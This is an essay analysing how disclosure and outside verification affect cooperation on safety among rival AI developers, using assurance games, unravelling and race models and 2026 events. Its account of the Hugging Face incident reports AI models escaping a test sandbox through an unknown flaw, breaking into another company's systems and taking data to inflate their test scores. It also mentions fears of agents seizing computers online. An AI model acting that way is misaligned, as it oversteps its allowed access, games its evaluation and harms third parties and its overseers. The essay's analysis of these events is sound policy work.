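# Disclosure and verification as conditions for cooperation among AI developers

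## Why do rival AI companies need to believe each other about safety?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Meta. Chinese developers are catching up, with models that anyone can download. Leaders of the American companies say they would take more care, or slow down, if their rivals did the same, but each company keeps secret most of the evidence that would show whether it was doing so. Whether rivals can cooperate on safety therefore depends heavily on how well disclosure works, in which a developer tells someone what it does, and on how well verification works, in which outsiders check what they are told against evidence the developer does not fully control.

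The companies compete for customers, investment, researchers and computing hardware, and a lot of money is at stake. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public.

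### What carefulness costs

Precautions take money and time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a careful company has to test its systems, study their likely effects on society, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. The delay may hurt the company more than the expense of testing, because the first company to market can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals do.

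Drug makers and airlines are also tempted to skimp on safety, yet their products are fairly safe. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, argued that this is because customers, courts and regulators make a careless company pay for most of the damage it does. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, and some harms are too diffuse for a court to hold one firm responsible. Some of the damage also falls on people who never bought the product, just as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. A company that does not pay for a harm will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

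Suppose one developer cuts its testing to move faster. Its chance of finishing first goes up and everyone else's goes down, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they all have, the ranking is about the same as before, but every system is riskier. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each believes that cutting its testing is in its own interest.

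The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, but Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that they often do better. Askell and colleagues offered their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. People inside and outside the industry now describe the race in similarly pessimistic terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a commercially driven "race to the bottom", and Karpf agrees, despite thinking that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Developers' accounts of the race deserve some caution, since a company in a hurry has a motive to believe that its rivals leave it no choice.

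### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Cooperation here means taking precautions, sharing safety information or keeping to common limits while still competing. Askell and colleagues were careful to say that companies which cooperate on safety go on competing over research and products. They modelled the choice as a game between two companies, each of which either takes care or does not. Call a company's payoff *a* if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if neither takes care. Let *p* be the probability, in this company's estimate, that its rival will take care. Taking care is then the better bet when

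*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

In an invented example where *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the company should take care only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so. If *c* is 5 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The company then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so no value of *p* is high enough to justify taking care.

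Axios called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a company would gain by cheating even if it were certain of its rival's good faith, so better information about the rival would not give it a reason to cooperate. Verification helps where the payoffs are closer to those of an assurance game. A legal penalty for carelessness would move them in that direction. Repeated dealings can too, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, though only if its rivals notice the breach.

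Each of the five letters in the inequality stands for one of the five factors. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, gives everyday examples.

When a company trusts its rivals more, *p* is higher. A company can raise its rivals' confidence by showing what it spends on safety, publicly committing to a standard, or working with them on shared safety tests. Trust and distrust both reinforce themselves. If a company visibly loses trust in a rival, that rival has a reason to trust it less in return.

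Shared upside means that *a*, the gain when everyone takes care, is high. Fraud and risk specialists from competing firms already meet to share information because doing so reduces fraud losses for all of them.

Low exposure means that a company loses little by taking care when its rivals do not, so *b* is not too bad. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because the latter could not sell in the EU.

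Low advantage means that *c*, the reward for being the only careless firm, is small. For example, a firm that departs from the standard USB connector shape gains nothing, because its plug fits hardly any devices.

Shared downside means that *d* is low, so everyone suffers if nobody takes care. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up and paid for their own body to inspect plants, because one operator's failure had damaged them all.

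In the invented example, improving any one of the four payoffs by one point lowers the confidence a company needs from two-thirds to one half. Trust and incentives can therefore substitute for each other up to a point. A company that would lose little if betrayed may need only weak evidence about its rivals, but one that would lose its position in the industry will want strong evidence. Askell and colleagues noted that their model leaves out degrees of care, unintentional failures, and uncertainty about whether a company is keeping an agreement.

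### Four kinds of cooperation, and whom to tell

How much trust developers need depends on what they are trying to do together. They need the least to share incidents and safety findings. If a company reports a dangerous behaviour in its models, a competitor can usually check its own models for the same behaviour, and a false alarm wastes a few days' work. The reporting company takes the larger risk, because it could embarrass itself or give away useful research.

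Common standards require more trust. If developers agree to run certain tests before every release, each has to believe that the others really run them and hold back models that fail. Otherwise the standard mainly slows down the companies that honour it. When companies test one another's models, the owner has to let a competitor probe a valuable product, perhaps before launch, and trust it not to exploit what it learns. The tester also has to believe that the model it receives is the one the owner will actually use.

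Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, requires more trust than any other form of cooperation. A developer that keeps to such a limit while a rival secretly breaks it could lose its place at the front, so developers are most exposed here, and a rival also gains the most by cheating. Evidence of cheating is hardest to get because the breach would happen inside the rival's own data centres, with models that nobody outside has seen.

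Disclosure alone can do much to support the first kind of cooperation. It helps much less with pacing, where a company has the strongest motive to distort the truth. A developer discloses its test results by publishing them, but readers must still take its word for them. Verification requires an outside tester to repeat the tests on the same model or read the original records.

It also matters who receives the information. A developer can address the public, its rivals, a government or an evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests models or examines a company's practices. Public disclosure puts a company's reputation at stake, but it also informs competitors and hackers. The information is meant to change rivals' conduct, but rivals are also best placed to profit from it. A government can keep the information secret and punish a company for lying, though the company may fear that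 candour will bring new rules. An evaluator can examine confidential material and publish only a conclusion, which helps the public, rivals and governments to the extent that they trust the evaluator.

### The summer of 2026

Much of this was theory until an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 made it pressing. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes what happened when the company tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had closed off the test environment except for a limited connection to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems and from there reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them score higher on the test.

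Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). No law obliged OpenAI to come forward. Booth found that the relevant statutes in California and New York apply only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

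Competitors and researchers wanted far more detail than the first account gave. Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of its rival Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. Schulman wanted to know, among other things, whether the model directing the work had known about the hacking. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and for OpenAI to release the details so that the whole industry could study them.

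OpenAI later published a full technical report. Its summary of that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, attributed the episode mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and noted that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security failure. By September, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it had concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones at odds with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. A developer's early account can therefore mislead without any dishonesty, because the developer does not yet know what happened. That is a reason for outside checks even among companies that trust each other's motives.

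Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators away from managers' decisions and the environment in which the models ran. By then, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Booth's article supports their argument: an OpenAI employee said that the company did not, by default, monitor the system on which it evaluates models. The employee also said that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Rivals deciding how far to rely on OpenAI's precautions would want to know both things but cannot see either from outside.

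A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Schulman, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

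The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit advocacy group, many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that the companies were looking for a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. This is the preference of a player in an assurance game, but it is easy to express, and signing a request for tools does not show what a company would do once the tools existed.

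In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could seize control of computers across the internet. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

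His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
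3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei called the first step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. He thinks the steps need not come strictly in order, but the logic of the assurance game favours starting with this one. A developer that lets evaluators in exposes itself much less than one that slows down alone, and gives its rivals a reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

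Karpf objected that an industry should not police itself, and that the man proposing the limits ran the company then leading the race. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Evaluators inside Anthropic could establish whether it keeps its own promises, but not who should set the limits. On that question, Amodei has also turned to lawmakers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for legislation alongside a list of steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

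## How does secrecy feed distrust, and distrust feed secrecy?

If Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators in works, it will do so by breaking a cycle in which secrecy and distrust keep each other going. The cycle could trap companies that would all prefer to be careful, and nobody has to lie for it to start:

1. A company keeps its safety records and training methods to itself. It may have ordinary reasons, since rivals could copy the methods and hackers could use the records.
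2. Its rivals cannot tell how careful it is. They know how much pressure it is under to move fast, so they guess that it is cutting corners.
3. They cut corners too, or refuse to promise anything that would slow them down.
4. They now have less to show and more to lose from showing it, so they disclose less. The first company takes this as a sign that it was right to worry.

We can use game theory to work out when each step follows from the one before, and the events of 2026 are a partial test of whether AI companies behave this way.

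### What a promise is worth

In the invented assurance game from the previous section, a company's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company goes fast** | 3 | 2 |

As before, *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, and care pays only when it is above 2/3.

Suppose the company puts *p* at 0.5, so it plans to go fast. Then the rival announces that it is careful. A careful rival would say this, but so would a fast one, because a fast rival gets 3 if the company is careful and only 2 if it isn't. The announcement therefore doesn't help the company tell which kind of rival it faces, and *p* stays at 0.5. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it.

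Now suppose an outside checker examines the rival. The checker passes 90% of careful companies and mistakenly passes 20% of careless ones. Out of 100 possible rivals, 50 are careful and 45 of those pass, while 50 are careless and 10 of those pass. So 45 of the 55 that pass are careful. A pass therefore raises *p* to about 0.82, and the company should then be careful too. A fail would lower *p* to about 0.11.

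A lenient checker is much less useful. If it passed 60% of careless companies, a pass would raise *p* only to 0.6, and the company would still go fast. Even a pass from the stricter checker would leave a company that began with *p* at 0.3 at only 0.66, just short of what it needs. Evidence that would be enough for a neutral rival may therefore not be enough for a suspicious one.

The rival faces the same problem in reverse. Suppose a company is 80% sure that its rival wants both of them to be careful, and thinks there is an 80% chance that such a rival trusts it enough to act on that wish. The chance that the rival will be careful is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is again too low. Two companies can therefore end up racing even if both have good intentions and each is fairly sure that the other does too. They need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the facts, knows that the other knows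 them, and so on. John Schulman said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped to establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

Published evidence can create common knowledge in a way that a private briefing cannot, as Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued. Ajeya Cotra works at the evaluator METR. She also pointed out a problem that openness alone would not solve. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are, in her view, too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Some of the evidence that rivals lack is secret, but much of it does not exist yet. Cotra therefore puts producing evidence ahead of verifying claims. (More information is not always good for safety either: in some models of races, knowing where rivals stand makes companies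 take more risks.)

### When cheating pays

As the previous section explained, trusting the rival is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company gets 5 if it alone goes fast, 3 if both companies are careful, and 1 if both go fast.

If the companies face this choice again and again, the threat of retaliation can still keep them careful, but how well it works depends on how soon the victim notices the cheating. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Suppose that a company which catches its rival cheating goes fast for ever after. A company that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period. A cheat gets 5 in each of the *k* periods before its rival notices, and 1 in every period after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

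3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ, which simplifies to *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

*δ* must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices cheating after one period, and at least about 0.84 if noticing takes four. Verification supports cooperation here by shortening the time in which a cheater benefits, but it helps little unless the victim can respond.

A company should also use a lower *δ* if it thinks the race may soon be over. If it sees a 20% chance in each period that someone will win outright, which would make later punishment irrelevant, its *δ* is at most 0.8. It would then keep an agreement that exposed cheats after one period, but break one that took four periods to do so. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with weaker reasons to cooperate. Companies therefore need to detect cheating sooner if AI research speeds itself up more quickly.

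A company may mistake a rival's delay or accident for a betrayal. If its rule is to punish betrayal forever, that mistake would wreck an agreement both sides had kept. Askell and colleagues recommended some forgiveness for this reason. But a forgiving company is more tempting to exploit, which makes accurate evidence even more valuable.

Which of the two games AI developers are in depends on whether winning a race is better than not having one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out how advocates of racing see the payoffs, mainly for states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) An actor gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if everybody does and 0 for holding back alone. These are the numbers in the table above with the 3 and the 4 swapped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum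 think winning a race is no better than not having one, because racing adds catastrophic risks that the winner would share, and because the winner may not end up dominating anyone. They allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, which is also how a player in an assurance game would reason. If they are right, evidence about the opponent matters a great deal.

### When self-defence looks like attack

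Political scientists call a similar trap among states the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A state that only wants security buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure what they are for, so it buys some too, and the first state then feels it needs more. The classic account is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article in *World Politics*, explains that how bad the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

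It is hard to tell an AI developer that wants to study safety from one that only wants to win. Studying the safety of the most capable models requires having such models, so the first developer buys the same chips, hires the same people and runs the same kind of training as the second. Amodei argues that a careful company can raise the industry's standards, and does so best when it is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals can see the acceleration but have to take the company's motive on trust. Records of how a developer divides its computing power, or of what it did when a model failed a test, would help rivals tell the two kinds of developer apart.

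Jervis's spiral between states only partly describes AI companies. In the spiral, both sides want only safety, so their fear of each other is mistaken. AI companies are trying to take each other's customers, so some of their suspicion is accurate.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, from whom Askell and colleagues take their idea of trust, has studied how a well-meaning state can reassure one that fears exploitation. His answer is a costly signal, a gesture that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to make. The payoffs in the table suggest that such gestures need careful design. If the honest company persuades its rival to be careful, its payoff rises from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. A dishonest company that persuades its rival to be careful and then goes fast would see its payoff rise from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. It would therefore spend more than the honest company on any gesture that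 costs them both the same, such as funding a safety conference. Letting evaluators in is a better signal because it hurts a careless company more, since the evaluators have more to find there.

### What silence means

If secrecy makes rivals suspicious, careful companies ought to disclose information. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under ideal conditions they would, and that nearly all other companies would then have to disclose too.

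Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common, and can publish it for free in a form that others can check. If nobody publishes, rivals assume that each company scores 50, the average. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those companies do, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, so rivals should treat silence as a sign of a low score.

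Silence among AI companies has plainly not unravelled in this way, partly because disclosure can give away methods, show hackers where to look or invite a lawsuit. Suppose these risks are as bad for a company as losing 10 points. A company then publishes only if its score minus 10 beats the average score of the silent companies, so those below 20 keep quiet. If the risks are as bad as losing 40 points, everyone below 80 keeps quiet. If "careful" means a score above 50, three-fifths of the careful companies are then silent. A rival should put the chance that a silent company is careful at only three in eight, well below the two-thirds it would need before taking care itself.

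Distrust feeds back into secrecy because disclosure looks riskier to a company that expects its rivals to copy its methods or quote its failures to customers and regulators. As the risk grows, more of the careful companies stop disclosing, and it becomes harder to tell them from the careless ones. States weigh a similar trade-off when they decide whether to let weapons inspectors in. Cotra reports that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, so AI companies learn about each other mainly from public documents, which everyone else can read too. Researchers at these companies have told her that they read rivals' papers and reports to see how those rivals handle practical problems, but that the documents rarely go into enough detail.

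Unravelling fails completely if nobody can check the scores, because every company would then claim 100. It also works less well when companies do not know their own scores. OpenAI took weeks to determine what its models had done in the Hugging Face incident, and a company that is silent during such a period may not yet have reliable information to disclose.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

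Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its precautions because of its competitors. In September 2023 it published a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes what Anthropic promised in the first version. The company would pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

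A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

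In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
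- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

The February change is good evidence that expectations about rivals affect a company's promises, but weak evidence that secrecy produced those expectations. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a low estimate of *p*, as the cycle would predict. But the executive sounded confident about what competitors were doing, and Anthropic did not complain that they were too secretive. If the estimate was right, more disclosure would only have confirmed it.

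An appendix to the new policy fits the theory better, because it makes some of Anthropic's caution depend on evidence about competitors. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until it matches or exceeds their precautions. If it has clear evidence that nobody else is close to such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make that case itself. Askell and colleagues had noted that a company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it might not delay its work.

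The first two cases leave a large gap between them. A company with close competitors and little evidence about them has promised no delay, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Requiring "every" competitor to qualify widens the gap. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of qualifying, the chance that all five do is only 59%. In the spring, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That may reassure people who trust its judgment, but competitors cannot plan around it because Anthropic may never pause.

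The change also made other people more suspicious. Amodei had earlier told an interviewer that Anthropic, unlike some other companies, had a good history of sticking to its commitments (The Singju Post published a transcript). After the change, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had expected its rivals to race, and the change gave them and everyone else a reason to expect the same of Anthropic.

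The cycle can also run in the other direction. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei thinks recruitment plays a large part in effects like this. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. On this account, companies compete to look careful, which gives them a reason to disclose more. But a rival can copy a published policy without doing the work behind it, and the 2023 promise shows how easily a company can withdraw a commitment.

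### What rival executives say about each other

The heads of the two best-known AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, are on bad terms. In early 2026, the Trump administration announced a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI and said it would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Amodei wrote an internal memo, apparently within hours, which later leaked. According to Fortune (2026), he called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and Altman's public statements about it "straight up lies". Amodei later apologised.

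The quarrel was partly about safeguards in a contract that the public had not seen. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days later, OpenAI said it was renegotiating the agreement, which it called "rushed", to add explicit bans on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment suggests that the original wording left room for doubt, but it does not show that Altman had lied. If both companies had been able to read the contract from the start, they could have argued about its terms instead of each other's honesty.

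Their distrust is much older than that contract. Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. The journalist Kevin Roose described the split in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to Long Yue's summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately. Altman sent one, but Amodei later claimed to have found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. By then, according to the same account, Amodei was keeping a record of times he believed Altman had misled him.

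This is one side's account of a falling-out, but Amodei formed his opinion of Altman inside the company, with far more access than any outside evaluator is likely to get. A better safety report from OpenAI would not change that opinion. Verification may still help two such people deal with each other, because it lets a company rely on a fact without relying on the person who reports it. Six months after the memo, Altman welcomed Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, so their dislike has not ruled out cooperation altogether.

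### Would profit explain it just as well?

A company that cared only about money would also guard its methods, release models quickly and blame its rivals for the hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described strong financial pressure. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and frontier developers have to outpace their competitors to earn a return on that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions. Olson (2026) reported in September, in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, that observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion.

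The profit motive explains the timing of Anthropic's policy change about as well as distrust does. The company said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the levels where the hardest requirements would apply. A business protecting its income would drop an expensive promise before it had to keep it, and so would a player in an assurance game who had stopped trusting the other players. The Pentagon dispute is no easier to interpret, since OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customer.

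Some events in 2026 don't fit either explanation well. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) so that they could improve safety. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. The companies took these steps without waiting for proof that rivals would do the same. They may have sacrificed little, because a company whose models break into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop and fix them. Outsiders also have only the companies' own accounts of how much they slowed down. Still, the steps suggest that the payoff for taking care alone is sometimes better than the zero in the table.

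Motives are probably mixed, even within one company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to AI company staff, told Mills that the staff constantly ask themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Askell and colleagues did not believe that companies seek only profit, though they assumed it in much of their analysis, and they warned that the assumption can fulfil itself. If everyone expects a company to put profit first, its rivals will race against it, which will make it harder for the company to be careful.

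The two explanations imply different responses to good evidence. If distrust is the main obstacle, a company with solid proof that its rivals were being careful would become more careful itself, whereas if profit is the main obstacle, the proof would change nothing unless cheating also carried a penalty. Anthropic's appendix describes the conditions for testing this. Competitors would have to supply the strong evidence Anthropic asks for, and Anthropic would then have to delay a model it could otherwise sell.

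## Can telling rivals more make a race more dangerous?

Disclosure breaks the cycle of secrecy and distrust only if companies become more careful when they learn about their rivals. A company that discovers a competitor close behind it may instead cut short safety tests that it would otherwise have finished. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known version of this objection, using a short mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

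### The arithmetic of a close race

Each team has a capability (how good it is at building AI) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

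A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

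*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is above 1). This is the highest level that does not tempt the laggard to overtake. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

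Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. They assumed that a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams with enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

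| *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak sees little to gain from cutting corners. But AI companies test their models constantly and know a good deal about their own capabilities, so only the last two columns are realistic.

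Openness is the more dangerous of those two when *µ* is 3. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is rare. When both capabilities are public, any two teams with similar capabilities take risks, however strong they are. Openness is safer in the first two rows, but at maximum enmity it is never safer than letting each team know only its own capability. The abstract's claim that more information increases the danger is therefore broader than the paper's results.

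### Races that depend on luck

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

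where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 10, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73% of the time. When *m* is 1, it wins only 52% of the time.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but neglect safety to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the example they plotted, openness was safer until *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reached about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

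They illustrated both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed that it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In this case ignorance sped up the race, whereas the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans a real Soviet achievement, which they hurried to match within four months. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety. Khrushchev's boast was also false, and reliable evidence of the true number might have prevented the panic.

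AI may be moving towards the dangerous end of this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in their late stages, when researchers know what works. Recursive self-improvement could also make a small lead grow quickly. But the race may be less decisive than companies think, since latecomers can copy the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself lead competitors to take needless risks.

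The competitors cannot make agreements in either model. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can make its conduct depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also conceded that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### How capable, or how careful?

In both models, competitors learn how capable their rivals are, but in an assurance game a company needs to know how careful its rival is. The objection to openness is much stronger for information about capability than about care.

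Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, later assessed several kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that sharing code and scientific findings could make the final stage of a race closer, because everyone would have the same algorithms. Suppose a leader needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. If many rivals are nearly level with it, the leader would lose its lead by taking those months, and at least one rival may be willing to go ahead without the safeguards. The leader would also lose its lead if it adopted a safety measure that made its system much slower.

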